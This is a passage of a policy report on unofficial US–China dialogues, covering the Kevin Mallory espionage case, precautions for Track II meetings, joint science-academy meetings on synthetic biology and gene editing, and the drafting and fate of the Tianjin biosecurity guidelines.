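Mallory seems to have understood the arrangement. In May 2017 he wrote to his contact, "Your object is to gain information, and my object is to be paid". Hong Kong Free Press (2019) reported that he received $25,000. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former CIA Officer Sentenced to Prison for Espionage*, the trial evidence included video of Mallory scanning secret documents at a FedEx store. Yang had given him a phone for covert messages, and Mallory used it to send at least two documents. One of the documents he had prepared to send contained details that identified human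 sources, who could have been badly harmed.

A jury convicted Mallory in June 2018. The judge then threw out two counts, for delivering and attempting to deliver the information, because prosecutors had brought them in the wrong district. The conspiracy conviction stood, and in May 2019 he received 20 years in prison. An appeals court upheld the conviction in July 2022, according to The Federal Docket's *United States v. Mallory* (2022).

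The case shows that a Chinese intelligence officer can use an academic affiliation to make a first approach look normal. China specialists expect invitations to share their expertise with think tanks, and a fee makes such an invitation more attractive to a consultant who is short of money.

But Mallory did not meet Yang at a dialogue or through a dialogue partner. The case also doesn't show that the academy knew about Yang or employed him. Shambaugh considered the academy very much a scholarly institution, which may be why its name made good cover. Avoiding the real academy would not have protected Mallory from someone who only claimed to work there.

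Later approaches look similar. In *Chinese Communist Party think tank staffer offered to pay for sources* (2020), an Axios reporter described a LinkedIn contact who offered her money for the names of her sources. FDD (2025), an American think tank, found linked websites in the names of research institutes. Two of the websites had identical recruitment pages. ICIJ (2026) noted that in June 2026 the FBI warned people with security clearances about fake recruiters who pay for reports. In each case the approach was private and online. A dialogue might still help an intelligence service notice who is short of money or resentful of a former employer, but none of these cases is an example of that.

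### The case for talking to them anyway

If CICIR's researchers report to decision-makers, that makes the institute a risk, but it also gives Americans a way to warn those decision-makers. Shambaugh writes that think-tank staff sometimes carry specific messages to foreigners too, including some that officials can't express through their own channels. The typed transcript of his talk is alarming as an example of intelligence collection, but it would have helped him if he had wanted to spread a message around Beijing quickly.

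In November 2017, for example, the Americans warned CICIR about "backsliding." If the MSS had indeed taken over some of the PLA's commercial hacking, the warning may have reached the ministry that most needed to hear it, though there is no sign that the ministry changed its behavior.

An institute's usefulness as a channel depends on its standing with the leaders. *Assessing the Foreign Policy Influence of the Ministry of State Security* (Mattis 2011) argues that an intelligence service influences foreign policy through the quality of its reporting and its chief's access to the leaders. Several ministers of state security had little political influence. Shambaugh thought in 2002 that CICIR's influence had been falling since the mid-1990s. The ministry has since gained influence, and officials with state security backgrounds now hold senior posts, according to *China Leadership Monitor*. CICIR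 may therefore be a better channel today than when Shambaugh wrote, though a suspicious intelligence analyst could still interpret a sincere American remark as a trick.

Defenders of the talks also point out that the American side had ties to its own government. Its delegations to the CSIS–CICIR talks included serving officials, and the Pentagon paid for the nuclear dialogue. The Open Source Center's profile of CICIR has appendices listing the institute's meetings with foreign officials and scholars. Both governments wanted to learn from these talks, and Chinese participants had reason to assume their remarks would reach Washington.

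The comparison is weaker for the institutes themselves. CSIS is not a bureau of the CIA, and an American professor can publicly contradict the government without a sponsoring ministry objecting. A former official who now works at a university is also in a different position from an intelligence ministry employee who presents himself as a scholar.

Contact is easiest to justify when Americans want Beijing to know something, such as which attack would provoke retaliation. The strongest objections arise when the Americans know something Beijing wants to find out, or when they treat a friendly scholar's assurances as proof of what China intends. Ku recommends continuing to meet but applying an "MSS discount" to what most Chinese participants say.

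### Practical precautions

An agreed agenda helps because it makes unrelated questions stand out. If the topic is contact points between governments, participants can easily recognise and decline a request for details of an American company's network defences. But a rigid agenda also encourages the prepared statements that slowed the early nuclear talks.

Limits on technical detail matter most in subjects like cybersecurity and biosecurity. The Carnegie and Shanghai teams used only public sources and still wrote a detailed paper on nuclear command systems. In a scenario exercise, Americans can say how confident they would need to be before blaming another country for a cyberattack without explaining how they trace attacks. Participants in biosecurity talks can compare rules for screening synthetic DNA orders without discussing which orders might get past them.

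Before a meeting, organisers should tell participants what is known about the hosts, including any second job titles. Afterwards, participants should compare notes, because answers that seemed harmless separately may reveal more when combined. The National Committee's delegation ended its 2025 trip by meeting the American ambassador, who could hear their impressions while they were fresh. But if a government runs the briefings, private experts may start to look like its agents. Chinese participants probably receive warnings too, because the MSS runs programmes to alert universities and companies to foreign spying.

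Participants should be as careful after a meeting as during it. U.S. Army guidance lists these signs of attempted recruitment: flattery, unusual haste and paid reports on innocuous topics, followed by requests for non-public information. Dialogues could adopt a rule that follow-up requests go through the organisers and that participants refuse private fees from the hosts.

Finally, Americans can talk to more than one institute. Shambaugh found that Chinese institutes sent information up to their own sponsors and shared little with each other through formal channels, so a message given only to CICIR might never reach the Foreign Ministry or the army. Talking to a second institute with a different sponsor also lets Americans check what the first one told them. The China Institute of International Studies, which the Foreign Ministry had made its main institute for Track II by 2002, would be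 an obvious choice alongside CICIR.

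## What did joint meetings of science academies on synthetic biology achieve?

Americans could also reach China through its science academies, which bring in working biologists instead of foreign-policy analysts. American, British and Chinese academies held three meetings on synthetic biology in 2011 and 2012, then a summit on human gene editing in 2015. The synthetic biology meetings gave each country a fair picture of the others' plans but did not produce a common position. The summit's statement did not stop a Chinese scientist, He Jiankui, from creating gene-edited babies, but Chinese officials seem to have borrowed from it later when they wrote their own rules.

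### What is a national academy?

A national academy is a society of leading scientists or engineers who choose their own new members. Governments listen to academies because the members know the subject and an academy's view carries more weight than one professor's. Some academies are also legally required to give advice. The US National Academy of Sciences is a private, nonprofit body, but its 1863 charter from Congress requires it to advise the federal government, according to *Positioning Synthetic Biology to Meet the Challenges of the 21st Century* (Joyce, Mazza and Kendall, 2013), the summary report of the synthetic biology meetings. Britain's Royal Society and Royal Academy of Engineering also govern themselves, though both receive public money.

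The Chinese Academy of Sciences (CAS) elects eminent scientists too, but it is part of the state. It runs large research institutes, funds research and is the central government's main adviser on science policy. In 2023 CAS and the Chinese Academy of Engineering joined several ministries and a military commission in issuing China's rules on ethics review in science. An American academy can only recommend such rules. A partner like CAS is therefore closer to policymakers and probably less free to disagree with them in public.

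### The six academies

According to the National Academies' project page, the series grew out of a 2009 symposium that the Royal Society and the US academies held with the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries. The organisers then invited the two Chinese academies because China was investing heavily in science and biotechnology. The Alfred P. Sloan Foundation, an American charity, paid for most of the series. About 500 people attended the three meetings, including researchers, lawyers, ethicists, officials and people from companies.

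The academies met to discuss what synthetic biology could realistically offer, who should own biological parts, how governments should regulate the field, and whether it raised new biosafety or biosecurity concerns.

| Meeting | Main subjects | Where governance came in |
|---|---|---|
| London, 13–14 April 2011 | Progress so far, industrial uses, conditions for growth | Two talks on international governance |
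| Shanghai, 12–14 October 2011 | Designing genes, genomes and cells | One session on ethics and law |
| Washington, 12–13 June 2012 | National strategies, engineering tools, ownership | An ethics roundtable and two governance sessions |

The meetings spent little time on safety and security. No session title mentions either subject in the National Academies' copy of the London agenda, in the Shanghai programme (*Enabling Technology for Synthetic Biology*, 2011) or in the Washington programme (*Synthetic Biology for the Next Generation*, 2012).

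Unlike the cyber dialogues, these were public meetings at which officials spoke under their own names. Xian-en Zhang, who ran basic research at China's science ministry, spoke in both Shanghai and Washington. A State Department official chaired the session on national strategies, and Thomas Lee, an office director at the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, spoke in Shanghai. Outsiders can therefore see who said what, which is rarely possible with the CSIS–CICIR talks. But people are unlikely to propose risky ideas in public, and there is no sign that anyone did.

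### What did participants say about safety and regulation?

Edward You, an agent in the FBI's unit on biological weapons, made the fullest contribution on security. He said in Washington that the FBI talked regularly with scientists, students and amateur biologists, both to learn what they were doing and to teach them about misuse. He added that many life scientists had never heard of the Biological Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans such weapons. The FBI also sponsored iGEM, an international competition in which students engineer organisms. Joyce and colleagues do not describe a Chinese equivalent.

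The reports from the joint meetings mention the period's most practical security measure mainly in footnotes. In 2009, two industry groups had drawn up procedures under which companies that make DNA to order would check both the sequence and the customer. A terrorist who couldn't buy dangerous DNA from an American company might try a Chinese one, so this was an obvious subject for the three countries to take up, but they don't appear to have done so.

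The speakers could present different views on regulation without having to argue about them. In Shanghai, Anita Allen described the findings of a US presidential bioethics commission on which she sat. Obama had asked the commission to review the field after the J. Craig Venter Institute made a cell with a fully synthetic genome in 2010, and it concluded that no new regulation was needed at the time. The next speaker, Paul Gemmill, described a series of public discussions in Britain, where participants had advised against letting scientists regulate themselves and wanted British rules to match international ones.

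In Washington, Jaydee Hanson of the International Center for Technology Assessment, an American advocacy group, called for a moratorium on using synthetic biology to change human genetic make-up. Patrick Boyle, a young researcher, suggested that biologists should approach regulators early, before there were too many products to assess. The Chinese speakers made more general points. Guo-ping Zhao, who directed a CAS laboratory in Shanghai, said that China still had legal, ethical and security questions to answer and wanted to work on them with other countries.

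The countries differed most clearly in their national plans. China had drafted a roadmap with targets for 5, 10 and 20 years, and the 20-year targets included creating artificial microbial life. Britain also had a roadmap and was setting up a council under a minister to carry it out. The United States was spending about $140 million a year on research but had no overall plan, and a congressional staff member said that synthetic biology was "not getting much attention". Chinese and American participants also differed on patents. Gordon Zong, who handled technology transfer in Shanghai, said that patents had mattered little to the field's early growth in China, while American lawyers feared that overlapping patents would hinder researchers.

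This would have been useful to an official who wanted to know China's goals in synthetic biology, but much of it was in strategy documents that governments publish anyway.

### Did anyone follow up?

The organisers had planned a "joint report of the six parties", with British and Chinese experts among its reviewers. The US academies published the summary in 2013, and none of its three named reviewers was from a Chinese institution. According to a disclaimer, its statements are those of the writers or individual speakers and do not necessarily represent the views of the participants, the planners or the US academies. So none of the six academies that organised the series had taken a position it could later be held to.

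InsuranceNewsNet's *The Evolving Nature of Synthetic Biology* reproduces a panel transcript in which the host, apparently a US official, says they have just finished reading the summary and found it very interesting. No policy is known to have come from the summary.

A stronger sign of weak follow-up is that two participants in the six-academies series did not mention it when they called for a new international forum in 2022, ten years after the last meeting. Paul Freemont had spoken in London, and Richard Johnson had helped plan the Washington symposium, where he proposed a global roadmap for the field. In *A global forum on synthetic biology* (Dixon, Freemont and colleagues, 2022), they and two colleagues proposed that the forum start as a Track 1.5 dialogue and argued that some of the field's emerging issues did not fit naturally within any existing body. They cited a 2019 meeting of more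 than 15 countries on national roadmaps as a step towards the forum. None of the eight founding members they proposed was a national academy. The series probably left little behind if two of its participants did not think it worth citing as a precedent.

### The 2015 summit on gene editing

By 2015, scientists could use new techniques to change DNA in living cells far more accurately than before. Germline editing changes the DNA of an egg, a sperm or an early embryo. The resulting child can pass the change on to later generations, whereas a change to a patient's blood cells dies with the patient.

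The US National Academy of Sciences and National Academy of Medicine, the Royal Society and the Chinese Academy of Sciences (CAS) held a summit on human gene editing in Washington from 1 to 3 December 2015. The US academies seem to have started it, since a press release listed by the Innovative Genomics Institute describes the other two as joining. An organising committee of 12, including two CAS scientists, wrote the closing statement, the National Academies' *On Human Gene Editing* (2015).

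The committee supported laboratory research on embryos, provided that nobody used an edited embryo to start a pregnancy. It considered existing regulation adequate for treatments that affect only the patient. On germline editing, it concluded that any clinical use would be irresponsible "unless and until" two conditions held:

- researchers had resolved the relevant questions of safety and efficacy, after weighing the risks, benefits and alternatives;
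- there was broad societal consensus that the proposed use was appropriate.

Even then, doctors should proceed only under proper regulatory oversight. The committee said no proposed use met these criteria, but it wanted the question revisited regularly.

This is more specific than anything in the synthetic biology series, because a scientist can tell that it ruled out implanting an edited embryo in 2015. The second condition is much vaguer, because the committee did not say whose consensus it meant or how anyone would know it had been reached. BioCentury's *A meeting about a meeting* (2015) criticised the organisers for not recommending a ban and for putting off any attempt to set standards or a timetable.

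The committee also asked the academies to create a permanent international forum. The presidents of the four academies, including Chunli Bai of CAS, replied in the Royal Society's *International Gene Editing Summit* (2015) that they "stand ready to establish a continuing forum". Three years later, the second summit's organisers were still asking for such a forum.

### He Jiankui's experiment

On 26 November 2018, news broke that He Jiankui, a researcher at a university in Shenzhen, had edited human embryos to make the children resistant to HIV, and that twin girls had been born. The second summit was just opening in Hong Kong, and He presented his work there.

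The 2015 statement did not prevent this. It had no legal force and did not require scientists to tell anyone before starting an experiment. It may have discouraged other researchers, but nobody can know how many.

The first summit's statement was more useful after He Jiankui's procedure. Within days, the second summit's committee, which again included two members from Chinese institutions, condemned the procedure as irresponsible and said it had "failed to conform with international norms" (National Academies, *Statement by the Organizing Committee of the Second International Summit*, 2018). The committee criticised the weak medical reason for the procedure, the poor study design, the failure to protect the people involved and the secrecy. It called for an independent check of He's claims and an international registry of planned and ongoing experiments. Without the earlier statement, He could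 more easily have replied that no such norm existed. Because Chinese scientists had helped to write both statements, the criticism was also hard to dismiss as foreign.

The same committee was in some ways more permissive than the 2015 committee. It thought the time had come to define a path towards clinical trials, and its criteria included "attention to societal effects" rather than the broad societal consensus the 2015 committee had asked for.

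Prosecutors had trouble finding a Chinese law under which to charge He Jiankui, and *Advances in Synthetic Biology and Biosafety Governance* describes them as facing a dilemma. *The Criminal Law Regulatory Logic and Future Pathways of Gene Editing Technology* (Li, 2026) reports that before 2018 China had relied on administrative rules and ethical guidelines, such as those of 2003 on embryonic stem cells, without clear criminal liability. In December 2019 a Shenzhen court convicted He of "illegal medical practice" and sentenced him to three years in prison. Chinese authorities also barred him and two accomplices from work on assisted reproduction, according to the Center for Genetics and Society, an American advocacy group. A summit of academies could judge He's work morally, but his punishment depended on an offence that had little to do with gene editing.

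### How the summit's words reached Chinese rules

China then closed part of the gap with a revised criminal law, in force since March 2021, that bans implanting gene-edited or cloned human embryos in a person or an animal. The scandal is the obvious reason for the ban. *Responsible governance of human germline genome editing in China* (Peng, Lv et al., 2022) says that the scandal sped up Chinese legislation. Qi Zhou, who co-wrote the article, was one of the two CAS scientists on the 2015 committee.

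The summit's influence is easier to see in an ethical guideline from the medical subcommittee of China's National Science and Technology Ethics Commission (2024). The guideline's section on germline editing closely follows the 2015 statement.

| Point | Summit statement, 2015 | Chinese guideline, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Technical risk | Inaccurate or incomplete editing | The same |
| Spread | Hard to remove, and would not stay in one community or country | The same |
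| Permanent "enhancement" of some groups | Could worsen inequality or serve coercion | Could worsen inequality and harm human dignity |
| Clinical use now | Irresponsible | Irresponsible and not permitted |
| Conditions for reconsidering | Safety and efficacy, broad societal consensus, oversight | The same, plus rigorous evaluation |

Both texts also list harmful effects that are hard to predict, the interests of future generations, and the effect on human evolution. The guideline keeps the demand for broad consensus, which the 2018 committee had left out of its criteria, so the earlier statement looks like the source. The drafters dropped the reference to coercion and added the words "not permitted".

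This is stronger evidence of influence than exists for most of the cyber dialogues. The summit statement came before the Chinese rules, their wording matches it, and some people could have passed that wording on to the drafters. One is Zhai Xiaomei, a bioethicist on the 2018 committee. *Ethical Guideline for Human Genome Editing Research Issued* (Wang, 2024) reports that she explained the guideline to an official newspaper. The scandal explains why China wanted stricter rules, but not why they use these particular phrases. However, the statement was public, so Chinese drafters could have copied it even if CAS had never co-hosted the summit.

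The guideline has limited practical importance. In *China's ethics guidelines* (2024), Joy Zhang, who spoke on governance at the 2011 London symposium, counts it as at least the fourth national version of the ban. She adds that the commission lost its administrative role in 2023 and is now classed as a committee of academic experts. The criminal law matters more, but Li finds gaps there too, including scattered responsibility for enforcement and a weak connection between ethics review and prosecution.

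He Jiankui is free again. In an interview summarised in the Genetic Literacy Project's *Challenging bioethical taboos* (2024), he said he had resumed research on embryos and was following international rules. His claim to be following the rules could be true, since the 2015 statement allows such research if no pregnancy follows.

### Does it help to have more than two countries?

Including a third country can make it politically easier for the other two to agree. A Chinese scientist who signs a statement alongside British, German and Canadian colleagues doesn't seem to be giving in to Washington. Chinese participants in the cyber talks had often preferred the United Nations to smaller groups for a similar reason. None of the academies' Chinese participants is on record as saying that this mattered to them, but it could have. If an American academy alone had condemned He Jiankui, its statement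 would have been easier to present as an attack on Chinese science.

The case that involving more countries helps meetings continue is weaker. The Academy of Sciences of Hong Kong replaced CAS as a host of the second gene-editing summit, and another summit followed some years later. A two-country meeting can't continue if one side withdraws. But the six-academies series stopped after its three planned meetings, while a bilateral series between CAS and the Australian Academy of Science reached its thirteenth annual symposium in 2017, on synthetic biology. A standing commitment to meet every year seems to matter more than the number of countries.

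Having more participants also makes it harder to agree on anything specific, and easier for each host to assume that another will follow up. The missing forum is the clearest example. Two-country talks can be just as vague, as the CSIS–CICIR joint paper was, but a small bilateral team can spend years on one difficult text. The Carnegie and Shanghai scholars did so on nuclear command systems, which neither country would have wanted to discuss before an audience of hundreds.

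The academies also had an easier task than the cyber experts, because no government wanted He's experiment to succeed and China gave up little by condemning it. The two countries later split much more seriously over biology, when cooperation on viruses broke down after COVID-19.

The two formats can also be used in sequence, with a small group drafting a text and a larger one then giving it authority. This is roughly what happened with the Tianjin biosecurity guidelines, which the academies' international network later endorsed.

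## How did a university partnership produce the Tianjin biosecurity guidelines?

The Tianjin guidelines are ten voluntary principles meant to stop people from misusing biological research. They began as a Chinese diplomatic proposal, which experts from Tianjin University, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security in Baltimore and an international network of science academies rewrote together over about six months in the first half of 2021. The governments they were written for have not formally adopted them, and there is little sign that the guidelines have changed how laboratories work.

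### China's proposal for a code of conduct

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons. It has no system for verifying that its members comply.

According to an article by the Tianjin University Center for Biosafety Research and Strategy, governments once negotiated a protocol to strengthen the convention, but the United States rejected the draft because it might hurt American security and commercial interests. A code of conduct for scientists is much less ambitious, and governments can promote one without letting outsiders into their laboratories. In 2006, the convention's members agreed that such codes were useful.

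China suggested a model code at a 2015 meeting of the members, and Pakistan joined as co-sponsor. The following year they submitted a nine-point draft, *Proposal for the development of a model code of conduct* (2016). They wanted that year's review conference to decide on a code or let later meetings approve one. The Tianjin centre, whose experts were the main drafters, reported in *Widespread attention on draft of Code of Conduct for Biological Scientists* (2016) that Russia, the United States, Britain and Iran had taken an interest, though that doesn't mean any of them supported the draft.

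In June 2018, the centre, the Chinese foreign ministry and the convention's small support office held an international workshop in Tianjin. Ljupčo Jivan Gjorgjinski, a Macedonian diplomat who chaired the convention's meetings that year, suggested naming the proposal after the city. That October, Tianjin experts discussed the code in Beijing at a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace event, *Establishing an International Code of Conduct for Biological Scientists* (2018).

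### When did the partnership begin?

Zha Daojiong, a professor of international relations at Peking University, writes that the collaboration between Tianjin and Johns Hopkins began in 2012 and that the US State Department and the Chinese foreign ministry supported it (*Amid tensions over Covid-19 origins, China and the world need to cooperate*, commentary, South China Morning Post).

The partners' own histories do not confirm the 2012 date. *Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines for codes of conduct for scientists* (Wang, Song and Zhang, 2021) traces the text to the 2016 proposal and the joint drafting to January 2021. The earliest joint event with a published report is a meeting in Washington in July 2019. Individual scientists may well have known each other before that, but the 2012 date is one commentator's recollection.

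There is much better evidence for the ministries' support, at least in 2021. Wang and colleagues, who all worked at Tianjin, acknowledge help from both ministries. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, the American partner, names a State Department office as the project's supporter in *International Guidelines for Biosecurity Ethics*. The InterAcademy Partnership, a network of academies, describes "close liaison" with both ministries in *IAP endorses Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines*. The three accounts are separate, but each comes from an institution that would benefit from looking well connected.

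### The Washington meeting of 2019

The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security hosted a one-day meeting on the safety and security of synthetic biology at a Washington hotel on 26 July 2019. More than 100 people attended, and the Open Philanthropy Project, an American funder, paid for it. Most of what is known about the meeting comes from the center's own report, *Biosafety and Biosecurity in the Era of Synthetic Biology* (2019).

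The speakers covered the field's promise, laboratory safety, each country's rules, international cooperation, the training of young scientists, and dual-use research. Officials from both governments took part openly. Xiaodong Lyu of the Chinese foreign ministry's disarmament department and Christopher Park of the State Department's office of biological policy spoke on the same panel.

Some of the Chinese speakers were frank about problems at home. Youhai Sun, the dean of Tianjin University's law school, said that China needed better enforcement and that the 2018 work on edited embryos had evaded Chinese regulations. Weiwen Zhang, who directs the Tianjin centre, said that institutions often implemented safety measures poorly and that too few experts worked on the subject. These remarks are more self-critical than anything Chinese participants are recorded as saying in the CSIS–CICIR cyber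 talks, although regulatory weaknesses are much easier to admit than espionage.

The report records no open disagreement between the two sides and emphasises their "many common views", as one would expect of a public meeting whose hosts wrote the account. The hardest question came from Tom Inglesby, the director of the Johns Hopkins centre, who asked in his opening remarks whether countries have any right to know when another country is doing work that could lead to the uncontrolled spread of a lethal pathogen. The report records no answer from either side. Later that day, David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist, said that some experiments are too dangerous to do and that governments should consider which ones.

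Gjorgjinski also attended and distinguished three kinds of code. A code of ethics sets out ideals, a code of conduct educates people, and a code of practice contains enforceable rules. The Tianjin text combines the first two.

The hosts tentatively planned another session in China for 2020, but the pandemic intervened, and they held their joint 2021 workshops online.

### One Chinese term for biosafety and biosecurity

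Chinese usually has one term, *shengwu anquan* (生物安全), for both biosafety, which concerns accidents, and biosecurity, which concerns theft and misuse.

The sponsors of the 2016 proposal submitted it in Chinese with an unofficial English translation, in which the same Chinese term appears as "bio-safety and security" in one paragraph and "biosecurity" in another. Tianjin University's *Chinese Experts Offer Solution to Synthetic Biology Security Challenges*, an English article about the 2019 meeting, uses "biosafety" for almost everything, including threats connected with biological weapons. It also calls a planned Chinese statute the "Biosafety Law", while most English texts call it the Biosecurity Law.

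The difficulty goes beyond vocabulary, because the Chinese concept is broader. The Asia Centre for Health Security compares the definition in that law, which China enacted in 2020, with those of international organisations. The World Health Organization's definition is about protecting dangerous organisms from loss, theft and misuse. The Chinese definition also covers public health, ecosystems, the steady development of biotechnology and the country's ability to protect its national security. An American who proposes a meeting on biosecurity may therefore have terrorists in mind, while the Chinese official who receives the invitation also thinks of epidemics and invasive species. The official may then send public health experts when the American wanted specialists in dual-use research.

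Chinese also has a narrower term, *shengwu anbao*, but Zha thinks the subject it describes is more sensitive because it involves the responsibilities of governments. He presents biosafety as the easier place to start.

There is no record of the translation problem causing trouble at the 2019 meeting, whose title used both English words. In 2021 the drafters addressed it in a closing note, where they wrote that the guidelines focus on intentional misuse but that preventing unintentional harm is "equally important and closely intertwined". Readers who know only one of the two languages can therefore tell what the guidelines are about, whichever word the translator chose.

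### How three institutions wrote the guidelines

Experts from Tianjin, Johns Hopkins and the InterAcademy Partnership (IAP), which has more than 140 member academies, began drafting the guidelines together in January 2021. They started from the China–Pakistan text. They also drew on the IAP's earlier statement on biosecurity and on the Hague Ethical Guidelines for chemists, according to a conference poster by the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2022). Peter McGrath, the IAP's coordinator, helped write and edit the text, and Iqbal Parker, a South African scientist, helped draft and review it.

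The three institutions held online workshops on 8 April and 26 May to get comments from scientists elsewhere. Wang and colleagues report that more than 20 scientists from 16 countries attended, while Johns Hopkins counts 15 countries. China's ambassador to the United Nations later referred to scientists from 21 countries. *The Biological Weapons Convention should endorse the Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines* (Gronvall, Wang and colleagues, 2022), written by the Americans and Chinese who ran the project, refers to more than 20 countries on six continents. The larger figures probably include people whom the drafters consulted outside the workshops. Even so, Wang and colleagues exaggerate when they write that "the international scientific community" formulated the guidelines, since only a few dozen people did so.

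The drafters presented their text at a webinar for the convention's members on 29 June, and the InterAcademy Partnership endorsed it on 7 July.

### What the ten principles ask for

Zhang Jun, the Chinese ambassador to the UN, had the full text of the guidelines circulated to the General Assembly with his *Letter dated 23 September 2021 from the Permanent Representative of China*. The guidelines' ten headings are ethical standards, laws and norms, responsible conduct, respect for research participants, management of the research process, education, publication, public engagement, the role of institutions, and international cooperation.

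Under the Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines, researchers should use biology for peaceful purposes, know the laws on biological weapons, consider at every stage how someone might misuse their work, and get regular training in ethics. The guidelines define "scientists" broadly enough to include people who fund, manage or oversee research.

Institutions have somewhat more practical duties. They should make sure that nobody uses their equipment, facilities or expertise for harmful purposes, set up ways to monitor and reduce risks, and train their staff. But the guidelines do not specify which experiments need review, who should do it, or what should happen to a laboratory that ignores the advice. A university that already had an ethics committee and an annual training course could accept all ten principles without changing anything.

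Other biosecurity codes preceded the Tianjin guidelines. The Dutch academy of sciences issued one in 2007, and Wang and colleagues list others from Japan, Malaysia, Australia and the United States. The drafters wanted a common text that institutions without a code could start from and others could use to update theirs.

### What changed from the Chinese draft

The wording of the 2016 draft changed much more than its structure. The draft's nine points reappear in the same order with similar headings, and the only new heading is education and training.

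| Subject | Chinese–Pakistani draft, 2016 | Tianjin guidelines, 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Publication | Restrain or stop the spread of findings that non-state actors might abuse or that threaten public health | Balance the benefits of publishing against the possible harm |
| Institutions | Monitor research in real time and create an independent risk committee | Set up "appropriate mechanisms" to monitor and reduce risks |
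| The public | Remove panic, and oppose invented incidents and news speculation | Explain benefits and risks, and address concerns and misunderstandings |
| Biological weapons | In the introduction, but in none of the nine points | In the principles on law and responsible conduct |

The change on publication matters most. Suppose a laboratory discovers how a harmless virus could become dangerous. Under the 2016 draft, someone would have to restrict or stop publication if a terrorist might abuse the finding. Under the 2021 text, the scientists and the journal weigh that danger against the benefits, such as helping others to develop a vaccine, and then decide whether to publish everything, leave out some of the method, or publish nothing. Western scientists would find this much easier to accept, but it is weaker because the people deciding often want to publish.

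The English translation of the earlier draft said institutions should improve the "censorship mechanism" for publications. The Chinese word, *shenhe* (审核), normally means review or vetting, which many Western laboratories also require for risky work. An American who read only the English might have concluded that China wanted the convention to endorse censorship.

It is unclear who proposed the softer wording. Johns Hopkins and the InterAcademy Partnership are the obvious candidates because they joined the drafting between the two versions, but scientists at the workshops also suggested revisions. This is one of the few unofficial US–China projects in which outsiders can compare the text before and after the other side worked on it. The later version drops some of the Chinese draft's strong language but keeps its framework and the name Tianjin.

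### What happened in Geneva

China introduced the guidelines at a meeting of the convention's experts in September 2021, while it was arguing with Washington about the origin of COVID-19. It then wanted the members to adopt them at their next review conference. In April 2022 Gigi Gronvall of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2022) spoke for them at a preparatory meeting. Three days later China and Pakistan, now with Brazil as a co-sponsor, submitted a working paper, *The Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines for Codes of Conduct for Scientists* (2022). They asked the conference to do two things:

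- endorse the guidelines and encourage people to use them voluntarily;
- have members exchange experience of spreading them, and report the results to the following conference.

The United States was not among the sponsors, although the State Department had supported the American half of the project. The US government may have been willing to see the guidelines endorsed but not to sponsor a Chinese initiative. The Tianjin centre described the guidelines as the first international biosecurity initiative to feature "Chinese solutions", which probably made sponsorship harder for American diplomats.

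The conference, which ended on 16 December 2022, adopted neither request. Endorsing the guidelines had broad support, but negotiators removed the endorsement in an attempt to reach consensus, according to CBW Events, which reports on the convention's meetings. *What's Next?*, published by the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), confirms that they dropped the references to the guidelines.

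The members decide by consensus, so a single country can block a text. The Arms Control Association's *BWC Review Conference Dispatch* describes how Russia wanted the final document to include its allegations about biological laboratories in Ukraine, which Ukraine and the United States strongly rejected. Negotiators saved the conference by cutting disputed passages and postponing difficult decisions. CBW Events' *The closing of the Review Conference and some reflections* (2023) calls this "consensus by deletion". There is no public evidence that anyone objected strongly to the guidelines themselves, and they may have been left out because of other disputes.

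The conference did create a working group to strengthen the convention, and the guidelines came up again there. A paragraph in the chair's draft of October 2025 would have members "welcome" them as "one of the useful models for voluntary use" (BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025)). This is less than China had asked for. Welcoming the guidelines is weaker than endorsing them, "one of" puts them alongside other codes, and the paragraph omits the requested reports on how widely people are using them.

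A year later, the group had still not agreed on even the weaker wording. CBW Events' *Closure of WG7, some reflections* (2025) records that the group failed to adopt a final report in December 2025. Its August 2026 session also ended with only a brief procedural report, according to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026), leaving five negotiating days before the group had to report to the 2027 review conference. In the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026), two of its staff describe a continuing dispute over how far countries may restrict transfers of biological materials and technology. The ten principles are mild, but this separate dispute could once again block them.

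### Has anyone used the guidelines?

There is good evidence that people have publicised the guidelines. The InterAcademy Partnership offers them in Arabic, Chinese, English, French, Russian and Spanish, and both it and the International Union of Biochemistry and Molecular Biology sent them to their members. The Johns Hopkins poster lists the union as an endorser, but Gronvall and colleagues later said only that it distributed the text. During the 2022 conference, the Chinese delegation, Tianjin University and London Metropolitan University held a session on using the guidelines in teaching, according to the BioWeapons Prevention Project (2022).

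It is much harder to find evidence that anyone changed a rule or procedure because of the Tianjin guidelines. Gronvall and colleagues hoped the guidelines would follow the example of the Hague guidelines, which chemistry associations built into professional training. But the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons commissioned and promoted the Hague text, and the Biological Weapons Convention has no comparable organisation. It has only a small support unit, to which the 2022 review conference added one temporary post.

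China's own rules don't clearly show the guidelines' influence either. The Biosecurity Law came before the guidelines, so it can't be a result of them. Later Chinese rules on research ethics include some of the same principles, but these are so general that the overlap is weak evidence of influence. The gene-editing summit's statement was easier to trace in Chinese rules because its wording was more distinctive.

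Synthetic DNA screening is a better test of Chinese practice, because the Tianjin centre has studied it and a company either checks an order or doesn't. The ten principles do not mention checking sequences or customers, although a company that followed the general advice on preventing misuse of biological products would presumably do so.

Weiwen Zhang's slides for his talk *Governance of Dual-Use Risks of Synthetic Biology* (2025) summarise a survey of Chinese DNA companies completed in March 2025. The companies screened orders with different software and standards. Some used a threshold of 50 nucleotides (the chemical letters of DNA) and others used 200. A high threshold may let a buyer get a dangerous sequence in short pieces. Some companies updated their databases only once a year. They relied too much on the customer's identity and lacked expert judgement. Many orders take about a day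 to produce, so slow screening delays the business. Profit margins are already very low, and the companies worried about the cost of mandatory screening.

They also applied high standards to international orders and low ones to domestic orders. This partly answers the worry that terrorists would turn to Chinese suppliers. On Zhang's evidence, the larger gap is in the standards for buyers inside China, and closing it is mainly up to Chinese regulators. That gap also shows how little the voluntary principles had achieved in China four years after the drafters finished them. To his credit, Zhang presented these weaknesses publicly to a foreign audience.

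### Why the project finished during the pandemic

The partnership probably succeeded mainly because its aim was modest. No country had to open its laboratories, share a pathogen or admit a mistake. The guidelines also concentrate on deliberate misuse, so the drafters could finish them without taking a position on whether COVID-19 came from a laboratory accident.

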